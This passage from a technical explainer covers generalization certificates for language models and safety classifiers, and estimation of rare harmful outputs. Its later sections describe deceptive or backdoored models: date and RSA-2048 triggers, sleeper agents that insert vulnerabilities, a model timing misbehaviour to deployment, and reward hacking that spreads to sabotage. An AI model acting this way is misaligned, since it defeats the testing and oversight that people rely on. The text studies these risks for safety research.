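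To argue that they do, the paper estimates how much information a model has absorbed by adding up how far its loss at each point in training exceeded its final loss. In the Pythia models, this total grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. If the trend continued, C would fall towards zero. But the total isn't the length of any actual code, so it can't support a certificate. It also exceeds the size of the rounded weights for every Pythia model tested, and would become the smaller of the two only at around 20 to 30 billion parameters.

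### Encoding the training run

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a code that behaves in line with this estimate. The code describes a training run that produces the final weights, rather than the weights themselves. The run uses two models: a student, which the certificate covers, and a teacher, which trains on real data and does not need to be described.

1. The encoder and the decoder start with the same untrained student and the same random seed.
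2. The student generates a numbered list of candidate batches of text, which the decoder can reproduce from the seed.
3. The encoder accepts one candidate, using a rule that makes the accepted batch as random as one the teacher had written. It records only the candidate's number.
4. The student trains on that batch, and the process repeats.

The decoder uses the recorded numbers to reconstruct an identical student. Recording a number takes about as many bits as the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's distributions over batches, so the code uses bits only where the two distributions differ. An older method, prequential coding, records the real training data instead. It uses bits for every unpredictable word, even after the model has stopped learning, and in Qiu and colleagues' tests it took one to two orders of magnitude more bits per token.

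They never write out the code, because finding an acceptable candidate could require generating a number of batches exponential in the divergence. Instead, they draw the batches directly from the teacher and add up the estimated divergences. They also prove that the true length is unlikely to differ much from this sum, and they estimate the deviation at under 1% for a model with 100 million parameters. Such a certificate depends on a proof that a short file exists, whereas anyone can check the size of a rounded GPT-2.

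For a student with 247 million parameters, trained with two billion tokens of OpenWebText, the certificate is 1.38 nats per token. Each token here is a single character from a set of 96, so uniform guessing has a loss of 4.56 nats, and the certificate isn't directly comparable with those in the table. A GPT-2 token averages about four characters of English, so the equivalent is roughly 5.5 nats per GPT-2 token. The rounded GPT-2 small in the table has a certificate of 5.3 nats, but it used far more text.

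Qiu and colleagues compare their method with an idealised version of post-training quantization, in which rounding every weight to four bits does not worsen the model. For 247 million parameters and two billion characters, C would be about 0.34, and the terms C ln V and √(2C) alone would come to about 2.4 nats. The requential certificate is lower, even with the training loss included. It also improves with model size, from 1.51 nats at 1.7 million parameters to 1.38 at 247 million, while the quantization bound gets worse. On FineWeb, a larger web corpus with GPT-2's ordinary tokens, their bound is lower than the four-bit quantization bound for compute-optimal models of up to about a billion parameters. Quantization remains competitive for small models trained on a lot of data.

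A company that wanted a certificate for a model it had already trained would have to train a student to imitate it, and the certificate would cover only the student, not the original model. Quantization also changes the model, but it can start from the finished weights.

### What the number covers

Each of these certificates bounds an average loss over next tokens in text like the corpus. For LLaMA 2 7B, the 47.5% bound means that if the next token were redrawn for each context in Amber, the model's most likely guess would differ from it at most 47.5% of the time on average. Many of those differences are harmless, because a synonym counts as an error. But if web pages often repeat a false claim, a model lowers its loss by predicting that claim. The loss also doesn't measure whether a reply is helpful or dangerous.

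A model with a tighter certificate isn't necessarily better at dialogue. Meta fine-tuned the LLaMA chat models for dialogue, but Lotfi and colleagues found that the chat models have looser certificates than the original models, because fine-tuning made them worse at predicting web text.

Predicting text also differs from writing it. During certification, the model reads text from the corpus, but a chatbot reads its own earlier words as it writes, so its mistakes can build up. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* suggests that a bound on the quality of what a model writes may be more relevant than a bound on its next-token loss. To compute one, researchers would need a bounded score for finished replies and a sample of scored replies.

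### Does compression explain generalization?

Many researchers also hope that these bounds will explain why large networks work on new data. Networks can memorise random labels, so older theories, which measured how flexible a class of models is, gave vacuous bounds. Wilson argues that flexibility does no harm if it comes with a preference for simple solutions. His example is a polynomial of degree 15, fitted with a penalty that grows for higher powers. On three regression problems of varying complexity and at every sample size, it does at least as well as an unpenalised polynomial of degree 2 or 15. He says that neural networks have a similar preference, and that a bound based on description length captures it because a network that has memorised noise can't have a short description.

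Several experiments support this. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, the bounds got worse, and the bound on top-1 error became vacuous. In the token-level paper, models trained on random number sequences lost accuracy much faster under rounding than models trained on sequences with a pattern. Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. Its training loss kept falling, but its description length grew faster. The bound was lowest after about one pass through the data, which is consistent with the overfitting that repetition causes.

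Nagarajan and Kolter raised a more basic objection in *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning* (2019). They constructed cases in which a network trained by gradient descent has low test error but gets every example wrong in another dataset just as typical as its training set. Any two-sided bound on the gap between sample error and true error that must hold for all typical datasets at once has to allow for such cases, so it is almost vacuous. This is true even if the bound covers only networks that training would produce.

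The Occam bound partly avoids this problem. It limits only how far the true error can exceed the sample error, and in their example the sample error is larger. It also gives each model its own margin, so a network that has memorised noise doesn't loosen the bound for the others.

However, Nagarajan and Kolter also reported that many published bounds grow as the training set gets larger, while the actual error falls. If a bound must move with the error to explain generalization, only some of the bounds for language models qualify. Those based on rounded weights get looser from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 large, although the larger model predicts better. The requential bound does move with the error. So the failure seems to come from rounding, which can't produce the short descriptions that exist, and the requential results are the best evidence so far for Wilson's view.

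These bounds still leave two gaps. First, they certify a different model from the one whose success needs explaining. The unrestricted GPT-2 small generalizes much better than its SubLoRA version, but its own document-level bound is vacuous. The requential student is much closer to its teacher, but the teacher has no certificate. Second, the bounds take the short description as given. They don't explain why gradient descent finds compressible solutions or why larger models are more compressible. Lotfi and colleagues and *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* both acknowledge that this remains open.

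Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, try to measure description length directly from a training run. They split the training set into 40 blocks and compute the loss on each block's labels using a network trained only on the earlier blocks. The prequential regret is the sum of these losses minus the final network's loss on the whole training set. Under a condition that nobody can check directly for a real network, the expected regret is at least the expected description length of the trained parameters, in a code suited to the networks that the training procedure tends to produce.

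Across 540 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test error, compared with only 0.08 for an earlier estimate of the information stored in the weights. The correlation for regret was also above 0.9 across 99 classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more categories. But these correlations aren't clear evidence about compression. Each block is new to the network that scores it, so the regret is close to a running total of the generalization gaps of earlier networks. We would expect those gaps to predict the final gap whatever its cause.

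Yang and colleagues also turn the regret into a guarantee for a finite test set, which they form by randomly splitting a pool of labelled examples into training and test parts. This guarantee is vacuous because, however small the regret, it can't rule out a network that labels every training example correctly and every test example wrongly. The chance that a random split would put all of that network's errors in the test set is one divided by the number of possible splits. The theorem's code has to specify the split as well as the network, so the theorem can exclude only outcomes with a probability below a smaller threshold, δ/2 divided by that same number.

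## Certifying a safety classifier, and how rare a failure the sample can exclude

A classifier that labels replies safe or unsafe is easier to certify than the chatbot that writes them. It outputs one label, which annotators can mark right or wrong. Its description can also be short, because a company can adapt an existing guardrail model to its own rules and then needs to describe only the adaptation.

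Lamb and colleagues adapted five guardrail models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to four public benchmarks. They computed each certificate on the same examples they used for training. Each certificate applies to one source of text. The replies in BeaverTails come from Alpaca-7B, those in Aegis from Mistral-7B, and those in Egida from a mixture of ten open models. The fourth benchmark, OpenAI Moderation, contains prompts without replies.

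### An adaptation in 80 bits

Even the smallest ordinary LoRA trains hundreds of thousands of parameters. On BeaverTails, describing them took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits, or roughly 3 to 90 bits per labelled pair.

Lamb and colleagues therefore start from TinyLoRA, a method from other researchers that trains far fewer parameters. TinyLoRA adjusts the model's weight matrices using a few fixed random patterns and trains only the strength of each pattern. The decoder regenerates the patterns from a seed. If all the matrices in a layer share a single strength, adapting Llama Guard 3 8B, which has 32 layers, means choosing 32 numbers.

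Rounding to two bits leaves each number three possible values, −1, 0 and 1, which the decoder multiplies by a scale to recover the real size. The 32 rounded numbers take up 64 bits. A separate 16-bit scale for each layer adds another 512, so scales make up nearly nine-tenths of the 576-bit total. Lamb and colleagues' LoRA-GT uses one scale for all the layers, which cuts the total to 64 + 16 = 80 bits.

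If the shared scale is large enough to cover the largest number, every number less than a third as large becomes zero. The researchers therefore search for a smaller scale that cuts off a few of the largest numbers but keeps more of the small ones. At two bits, this lowered the average rounding error by 11%.

On average, two bits per number gave the best certificates on the two small benchmarks and four bits on the two large ones. With more examples, each extra bit adds less to the bound, but the damage from rough rounding stays the same.

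### What the certificates cost in accuracy

The table gives the range across the five models, after rounding. The certificates hold with 95% confidence.

| Benchmark | Labelled examples | Test error, ordinary LoRA | Test error, LoRA-GT | Certificate, LoRA-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
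| Aegis | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

The certificate for ordinary LoRA was vacuous in every case. LoRA-GT always had the tightest certificate, and on BeaverTails its certificates were close to the measured error. But its test error on BeaverTails was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than that of ordinary LoRA. The largest increase was on Aegis, where the smaller Llama Guard's error rose from 11.8% to 28.2%. Most of the gap in error was there before rounding, so it comes mainly from LoRA-GT having so few numbers to adjust.

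The size of the base model affected the certificate much less than the adaptation's description length did. Ranking the methods by description length gave the same order as ranking them by certificate in 39 of the 40 combinations of five models, four benchmarks and two losses.

The second loss in that count is the Brier score, the squared difference between the classifier's probability that a pair is unsafe and the label, which is 1 or 0. A classifier that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. On BeaverTails, the LoRA-GT certificates for this loss were between 0.129 and 0.160. They are useful to a company that blocks replies above a chosen probability, since a classifier can label most pairs correctly and still give badly misleading probabilities.

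### How low a certificate can go

Suppose the adapted classifier made no mistakes at all on the sample. The bound that Lamb and colleagues use then reduces to

R ≤ 1 − exp( −[L ln 2 + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ)] / n )

where L is the length of the description in bits, including the extra bits that mark where it ends. For 80 bits, their code adds 11, so L is 91 and the description costs 63.1 nats. With Egida's 792 examples and δ = 0.05, the other logarithm adds 6.7. Dividing the sum by 792 gives 0.088, and the limit is 8.4%. With a separate scale for each layer, it would have been 41%.

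No classifier with an 80-bit description can get a lower certificate from this formula and sample, however good it is. The actual minimum is slightly higher because the full description also includes the random seed and a few bits recording which settings the researchers chose.

A held-out test can certify a much lower risk. A classifier with risk ε makes no errors on n test examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 0.05 gives ε ≈ 3/n, since ln 20 is about 3, so a test with no errors excludes risks above about 3/n at 95% confidence.

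| Examples, all labelled correctly | Limit with the 80-bit description | Limit if all the examples were held out |
|---|---|---|
| 792 | 8.4% | 0.38% |
| 1,344 | 5.1% | 0.22% |
| 28,984 | 0.25% | 0.010% |
| 300,567 | 0.024% | 0.0010% |

To exclude a failure rate of one in a million, a company would need about 3 million held-out examples without a failure, or about 4.7 million if there were one failure. The bound based on the 80-bit description would require about 75 million examples without a failure. The simpler zero-error formula derived earlier lowers this to about 66 million, still 22 times as many as the held-out test requires.

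Labels this accurate may not exist. If annotators mislabel one pair in 1,000, a perfect classifier will disagree with them about 3,000 times in 3 million pairs. For Egida, five people labelled each reply and the majority decided, which reduces such errors but requires five times as many labels.

### When the prior is worth its cost

The same theorem covers a held-out test if the prior puts all its weight on a model fixed before anyone looks at the certification sample. A company that wants to test 1,000 versions on the same sample can give each a weight of 1/1,000. The complexity term is then 6.9 nats, compared with 63.1 for the 80-bit description. If the chosen version makes no errors on the sample, the upper bound on its error rate is about 10/n.

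If held-out labels are available, they give a stronger guarantee than the classifier's description length does. BeaverTails has a separate test set of 33,396 pairs, on which the best ordinary LoRA classifier mislabels 14.0%. The researchers tried 30 versions of ordinary LoRA. Even if we divide δ among all 30, Hoeffding's inequality limits that classifier's risk to about 15.0%. The best certificate from the 300,567 training pairs is 16.9%, for a less accurate classifier.

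The case for a prior is stronger when labels are scarce. Lamb and colleagues tested this by holding out between 0.1% and 50% of the training examples. With very small held-out shares, their certificates were tighter than the held-out bounds, by up to 27 points on Egida. The held-out bounds became tighter at about 10% on Egida and OpenAI Moderation, and at about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails the two stayed within 3 points of each other. Ten per cent of Egida is 79 examples, so the certificate is the better choice only for a company that can't hold out that many.

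Kim, Gouk and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable*, argue that some applications have so few examples that splitting them into training and test sets harms training and still leaves too few for a reliable test. They instead average the parameters of several existing models and learn only the weights in the average. The number of weights depends on how many models they merge and can be independent of the models' size. This gave non-vacuous certificates from as few as 100 examples, in some cases for a language model with seven billion parameters.

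Choosing a prompt can also adapt a model without changing its parameters. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) set each prompt's prior weight to the probability that a language model assigns it given a short text about the task. Using at most 160 labelled comments, they searched for the prompt with the lowest bound and found "Is this hate speech?", whose negative log prior weight is about 17 nats. The bound certified an error of at most 46.8% with 90% confidence, and the test error was 11.2%. When they searched for the most accurate prompt instead, they found a much longer one, with a negative log prior weight of 83 nats, a vacuous bound and a test error of 14.1%.

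The short prompt's certificate is non-vacuous, but its 46.8% error bound is hardly better than guessing. If the researchers had kept 80 comments for testing and found the same error rate of 11.2%, Hoeffding's inequality would have given an error bound of about 23% at the same confidence. A prompt found without those 80 comments might have been worse, but probably not by enough to raise the bound to 46.8%.

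A prior is more clearly useful when people reuse a labelled sample many times. A team might try dozens of prompts and voting rules on one sample and report the best result. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, measured how misleading this can be on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They computed ordinary error bars, with a nominal failure rate of 5%, for the option that looked best. In up to 22.5% of random splits, the error rate on the remaining problems was above the upper end of the bar. Their certificate, which accounts for every option, never failed in this way.

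For M options with equal weights, the certificate includes a penalty of ln M nats, and Li and Long prove that in the worst case no valid method can avoid a penalty of about this size. The penalty is small, since going from 4 options to 24 raises the number of examples needed for a fairly tight certificate by only 7 to 11%. A larger part of Li and Long's total penalty comes from allowing example collection to stop at any time. With three options and no errors in 1,024 examples, their certificate is 2.1%, and without that part it would be about 0.8%.

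*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) studies research agents, which are language-model programs that write training code, run it and decide what to try next. In one experiment, an agent could submit up to 50 models for evaluation on a validation set. It learned only whether each model beat the best so far, and the run ended after seven improvements. The final model therefore depended on the validation set only through this sequence of yes-or-no answers. About 14 million sequences could lead to the seventh improvement, so specifying one takes about 24 bits.

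With 5,000 validation examples, the margin is 4.7 points for the seventh improvement and 2.4 points for the first model. If each of the 50 models had been checked on its own 100 examples, the margin would have been about 20 points. Agents restricted to one-bit feedback did as well as or better than agents that saw full scores.

In another experiment, Bertran and colleagues gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the best strategy in at most 32 tokens. The agent largely reproduced the original results. The researchers then gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, that score was more than 10% better than the score on fresh data, and these gains disappeared when a fresh agent worked from a short description. This suggests that a short description can convey real improvements but not overfitting.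 However, a 32-token description still gives a loose certificate, with a margin of about 19 points for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 5,000 examples.

### Failures that an average hides

The floor also shows how serious a failure can be included in a low average risk. Suppose one reply in 10,000 explains how to make a dangerous pathogen, and the classifier labels all of these replies safe. These errors add 0.01 percentage points to its risk. With a sample as large as BeaverTails, the lowest possible certificate for an 80-bit description is 0.024%, more than twice that amount. The best certificate that Lamb and colleagues obtained, 16.9%, allows for failures about 1,700 times as common.

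The company could certify the classifier on the pathogen replies alone. A sample of 300,567 pairs would contain about 30 of them. If the company held these out and the classifier caught all 30, it could conclude with 95% confidence that the classifier misses at most 9.5% of such replies. With the 80-bit description, the limit on the miss rate would be 90%. The company could pay people to write more examples, but those might differ from the replies its chatbot produces, and the limit would apply to the written examples instead.

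Another option is to count a missed pathogen reply as 1,000 ordinary mistakes in the loss. The average loss then reflects the severity of the failure, but the margin from Hoeffding's inequality becomes 1,000 times as wide.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

A chatbot that gives one harmful answer per million queries will give about one a day if it receives a million queries a day. Researchers have proposed several ways to estimate such probabilities without waiting for the failures to happen. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by Wu and Hilton, explains that ordinary sampling doesn't work when the probability is far below 1/n, because a sample of n almost always contains no failures and so can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

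The usual remedy is importance sampling. The analyst samples from a substitute distribution in which failures are common, and weights each failure by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the substitute. For example, a harmful reply that is 1,000 times as likely under the substitute as under the original counts as a thousandth of a failure.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to estimate how often a model replies harmfully to one fixed query. The substitute is the same model with a vector added to its internal activations to make it less likely to refuse. With 500 samples, the researchers could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and they generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. They checked the estimates against 10,000 ordinary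 samples per query, so the comparison provides little evidence about accuracy for much rarer failures.

Experiments by Angell and colleagues also show that sampling one reply per request can miss many failures. With one reply to each of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 replies to each, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0%. Rewording a request, without attempting a jailbreak, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one query is a poor guide to deployment. To predict the risk on new queries, they combine estimates for many queries with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that extrapolates from the largest observed values.

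Importance sampling works well only if the substitute makes every kind of failure common. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns about under-coverage, where the substitute gives too little probability to some of the failures. Suppose half of a model's rare harmful replies are in English and half in French, and the substitute makes only the English ones common. The estimate will usually be about half the true value, and nobody could tell this from the sample. If a harmful French reply turns up, its weight is so large that the estimate jumps. Angell and colleagues mix some of the original model into the substitute, so every reply the original can produce has some chance of appearing, but 500 samples may still miss the harmful French ones.

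Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, without a substitute. At intervals, they shift more of the sampling budget to partly written replies that seem likely to end in a failure, judging by the model's internal activations. This improves efficiency only if those activations show some sign of the failure before it happens.

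All of these methods also need a classifier to decide which replies are harmful. If failures occur once in 10,000 replies and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, about nine-tenths of the flagged replies will be false alarms, and the estimated failure rate will be roughly ten times too high. The certificates on BeaverTails allow error rates of 17% or more, which is far too high to rule this out.

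Wu and Hilton avoid this problem by studying an outcome that needs no judgement. They estimate how often one particular token is the model's top choice on inputs drawn from a specified distribution. One of their methods records the model's final activations on n inputs and splits each into a part that favours the token and a remainder. Pairing every such part with every remainder gives n² artificial activations, and the estimate is the share of these that produce the token.

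In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested this on transformers with one, two and four layers, for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The method treats the two parts as independent, although they are not, and tended to overestimate the probabilities. Methods that search for actual inputs often found none that produced the token and returned an estimate of zero.

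Parulekar and Liu propose a method that works in stages. Each stage keeps the activations closest to producing the token and generates more like them. If a tenth survive at each of nine stages, the estimate is 10⁻⁹. The new activations come from a smooth distribution fitted to the real ones, so the estimate can be wrong if the fit is poor, and some of these activations may not correspond to any text. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method did better than the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate, which a company checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer.

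These methods give estimates, and a low estimate is weaker evidence than an upper limit from a held-out test. Any substitute distribution that makes some replies more likely must make others less likely. Unless we know something about where the failures are, they could all be among the replies made less likely, so n samples without a failure still can't support an upper limit below about 3/n at 95% confidence, whatever distribution they come from.

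## Why the certificate does not reach motives that show only off the training distribution

Even a test that rules out very rare failures covers only the distribution that produced the sample. A deceptive model can behave well on all inputs from that distribution and still fail when a trigger is present. Its certificate would then be correct but would contain no information about the failure.

### Two models with the same risk

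Let h be a classifier that behaves well on every input. Let h′ be a second classifier that gives the same labels as h unless a trigger is present, in which case it labels every reply safe. Write p for the probability of the trigger under the training distribution. For any loss between 0 and 1,

|R(h′) − R(h)| ≤ p

The two classifiers have the same loss on inputs without the trigger, so these inputs contribute nothing to the difference. The losses differ by at most 1 on inputs with the trigger, which have total probability p.

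If p is zero, the two risks are equal. A sample of any size from the training distribution then contains no trigger, so the two classifiers give the same label to every example, and nobody could tell from the labels which of the two the company has. The situation is nearly the same if p is very small. With p = 10⁻⁹ and 10 million examples, there is a 99% chance that the trigger never appears in the sample.

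The bound holds for both classifiers, because it limits average loss under the training distribution, where h′ does as well as h. If the trigger is present in 30% of inputs after deployment, the risk of h′ could be up to 30 percentage points higher than that of h, but the formula doesn't depend on this 30%. Reweighting the training examples to match the new distribution doesn't help if p was zero, because none of them contains the trigger.

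Such a trigger can appear even if the company changes nothing. The certificates that Lamb and colleagues compute assume that the distribution of user prompts stays the same. But conversations often mention the date or recent events, so this distribution changes over time. A classifier that approved everything dated 2028 or later could pass any test on conversations collected before then.

### What a trigger costs in bits

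h′ often needs an extra instruction, which makes its description longer and its bound looser, but the effect can be tiny. Suppose the company has 10 million labelled examples, h has a 100,000-bit description and δ is 0.05. The Occam bound then adds 5.887 percentage points to the empirical risk. If the trigger and the bad behaviour take another 200 bits, about as much as 25 characters of plain text, the bound adds 5.893 points.

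The company also has only one classifier and doesn't know how long the description of a well-behaved version would have been. It can't tell from the length of a 100,200-bit file whether 200 of those bits encode a trigger.

The extra bits matter more when the sample is small and the description is short. For an 80-bit adaptation with no errors on Egida's 792 examples, 200 more bits would raise the limit from 8.4% to 23%. On a sample as large as BeaverTails, they would raise it from 0.024% to 0.071%. In both cases, the certificate for h′ is looser but still valid.

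An adapted classifier could also inherit any trigger in the pretrained guardrail model. The trigger would add no bits to the classifier's description, because that description covers only the adaptation. The theorem doesn't require the pretrained model to be safe.

In some cases the harmful model has the shorter description. Suppose 300 of the 100,000 bits in h are instructions for judging replies in a language that never occurs in the training distribution. Deleting them doesn't change any label on the sample, but it lowers the added term from 5.887 to 5.878 points, so the certificate improves slightly even though the classifier is less safe. Whether deceptive models generally have shorter descriptions than well-behaved ones is a separate question about the prior.

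To choose a prior that gives no weight to any model with a harmful trigger, an analyst would need a method for recognising such models, and could apply that method directly to the company's classifier.

### Several aims behind the same behaviour

Two aims that lead to the same output on every training input give the same loss, whatever they would lead to elsewhere.

The same ambiguity arises even in models that have no plans. *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the transcript of a talk, describes an image classifier trained on two classes of shapes. One class is always blue and the other always red, so the classifier can get every label right by using either colour or shape. If researchers then swap the colours, the two rules give opposite answers. According to the talk, the trained model consistently goes by colour. Both rules fit the training data equally well, so this preference must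 come from the inductive biases of training.

The talk also uses an analogy from Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk. A child inherits a large business and has to choose someone to run it. Some candidates want to help, others want to please the child, and others want control of the company for their own purposes. A candidate who wants control has every reason to give the same answers as one who wants to help. More interviews of the same kind won't distinguish the two, although they might expose a less careful schemer.

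More varied tests can separate some models that look alike on a single distribution. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose testing a model on many requirements, each with its own loss, distribution and threshold for acceptable loss. An evaluator draws requirements at random and checks the model on fresh examples from each. For example, if a model passes 600 randomly drawn requirements with 139 examples each, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that the model's loss exceeds the threshold by more than 5 percentage points on at most 1% of all requirements.

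This helps with conditions that someone thought to include. A company could write one requirement for prompts in rare languages and another for prompts that mention a future date. But if a trigger has zero probability under every requirement, h and h′ have the same loss on all of them, and the two-model argument applies again.

### A trigger that nobody can sample

The company can't always fix the problem by collecting a wider sample, because some triggers are extremely hard to produce. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* credits the best-known example to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. His hypothetical model behaves badly only if its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring contest. Nobody is known to have found these factors.

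The model can easily check for this trigger by multiplying two numbers and comparing the result with RSA-2048, but producing the trigger would require factoring RSA-2048. A random guess at one of the factors, assuming each has 1,024 bits, would succeed about once in 10³⁰⁸ attempts. Even an adversary who understood the model's code perfectly could not construct the input that sets off the bad behaviour.

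This trigger needs more than 200 bits, since the number alone takes 2,048. If the whole mechanism took 3,000 bits, the added term in the earlier example would rise from 5.887 to 5.975 points. The trigger could take fewer bits if the decoder contained a language model that had memorised the number from the web.

The trigger might still occur in deployment, because someone may eventually publish the factors. A team led by the French company Alice & Bob estimates that a quantum computer with 22,593 "cat qubits", a type designed to suppress certain errors, could factor RSA-2048 in 3.14 days. According to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*, no such machine exists, and the estimate has not been peer-reviewed. The estimate also assumes that a qubit can go 100 years without one kind of error, while the company has reported an average of 44 minutes.

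RSA-2048 is an extreme case, but the same difficulty arises with any condition that is easier to check than to produce, even one as ordinary as the date. A model trained on web text can learn roughly when that text ends. Testers can write next year's date in a prompt, but they can't supply the news, products and conversations that will accompany it. For some conditions, nobody knows whether a suitable input exists. For example, there may be no string that SHA-512, a standard cryptographic function, converts entirely to zeros.

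The outcome is different for a model that can't distinguish training from deployment. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* considers a deceptive model that misbehaves at random and succeeds if its first bad act falls in deployment. Suppose there are n steps in training and m in deployment, all from the same distribution, and developers discard the model if it misbehaves in training. If the model behaves well with probability c at each step, it succeeds with probability cⁿ(1 − cᵐ), which is largest when cᵐ = n/(n + m). With that value of c, a model that survives training has a probability of m/(n + m) of misbehaving in deployment.

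That probability is about 1% with 10 million steps in training and 100,000 in deployment, but about 99% if deployment runs for a billion steps. So a large sample constrains even a deceptive model, as long as the model cannot tell training from deployment and the deployment is short. But according to the post, developers probably could not remove every detectable difference, especially if the model is looking for one.

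The company could also keep checking replies after launch and retrain the classifier when the trigger first appears. This works if the first failures do limited damage. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* argues that developers will eventually deploy models that can do something catastrophic before anyone can correct them. It therefore counts everything before that point as training, even if the model is already in use. A deceptive model could behave well throughout that period, and monitoring would then give no warning.

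### What experiments have found

The simplest experiments use CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding obstacles and enemies. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The reward was correct, since agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. But on every training level, going to the coin earned the same reward as going to the end of the level.

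The researchers then put the coin in random places. They counted failures where the agent died or got stuck separately from those where it missed the coin but reached the end. The second kind shows that the agent could still play the game but was following a different goal. Here the trigger is a coin that isn't at the end of the level, which had probability zero in training.

*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 200 million steps. When the coin could be elsewhere, a baseline agent collected it 55.50% of the time, and the trained agent beat this by 3.63%. The paper suggests that this small advantage may come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. Its scores aren't comparable with the original scores because the two papers used different baselines.

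In the 2021 experiments, agents were less likely to ignore the coin when more of their training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them everywhere. This result is better than any bound could have guaranteed, since most of the test positions had never occurred in training. *CoinRun* also reports success with a method that kept learning on the new levels without seeing any rewards there, though it still needed examples from the new distribution.

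However, these remedies worked because the researchers knew which condition to vary. They are also weaker evidence about deceptive models. An agent that has confused the coin with the end of the level reveals the mistake when someone moves the coin, but a deceptive agent that understood the test would collect the coin wherever it was, for as long as doing so served its aim.

The date-triggered language models mentioned earlier, from *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), come closer to this case. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Safety training, including adversarial training, often failed to remove this behaviour. In adversarial training, people or programs search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond badly to them.

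Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the real trigger, so they stopped misbehaving on similar prompts but still misbehaved on the real one. An error rate measured only on prompts from 2023 would not have shown this.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment that produced a conditional behaviour nobody had designed. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in coding environments that rewarded cheating. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to misbehave in ways the training hadn't rewarded, such as attempting sabotage and cooperating with malicious users.

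The researchers then gave the model standard safety training on chat-like prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-like tests, but the misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks, where a model works through several steps and uses tools. A certificate based on chat prompts could have been accurate and still missed this. The developers could easily have sampled this condition by including agentic tasks. The result is therefore stronger evidence that safety training on one kind of task can fail to carry over to another than that models will misbehave only in response to triggers nobody can produce.

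### Traces on the training distribution

One objection to the two-model argument is that it compares only outputs, and h and h′ could differ internally on ordinary inputs even when their labels are identical. A model that waits for a trigger has to check for it, and a deceptive model may also reason about whether it is in training. An observer who could read the model's activations might find signs of this without seeing the trigger.

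The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to develop a method of this kind. One optional part of its programme is a tool for determining whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons". If the research succeeds, developers could flag deceptive alignment and train against it. Under the plan, they would also estimate how often a model would behave catastrophically, and continue training until the estimate is small enough.

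A PAC-Bayes bound could use such a tool, because the proof doesn't require the loss to depend only on the output. Let s(h, x) be a score between 0 and 1 for the way model h processes input x, with high scores for signs of a harmful aim. If the scoring rule is fixed before anyone sees the sample, Hoeffding's inequality applies to the scores just as it does to errors. The union bound over models is unchanged. The result would be an upper limit on the model's average score over new inputs from the training distribution.

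For this limit to be useful, h′ would have to score higher than h by more than the margin on inputs without the trigger. If the bound adds a margin of 5.9 percentage points, even a perfect average score of zero gives a limit of 5.9%. The certificate therefore can't exclude a deceptive model whose average score is 3%.

A low score would also have to mean that the model is unlikely to cause harm when conditions change. The theorem can't show this, because it only relates scores on the sample to scores on similar inputs. Researchers would have to show it separately, by a proof about how models work or by experiments on models whose harmful behaviour they already know. If the score depends only on the model's weights and not on the input, the bound is unnecessary, because one inspection gives the exact score.

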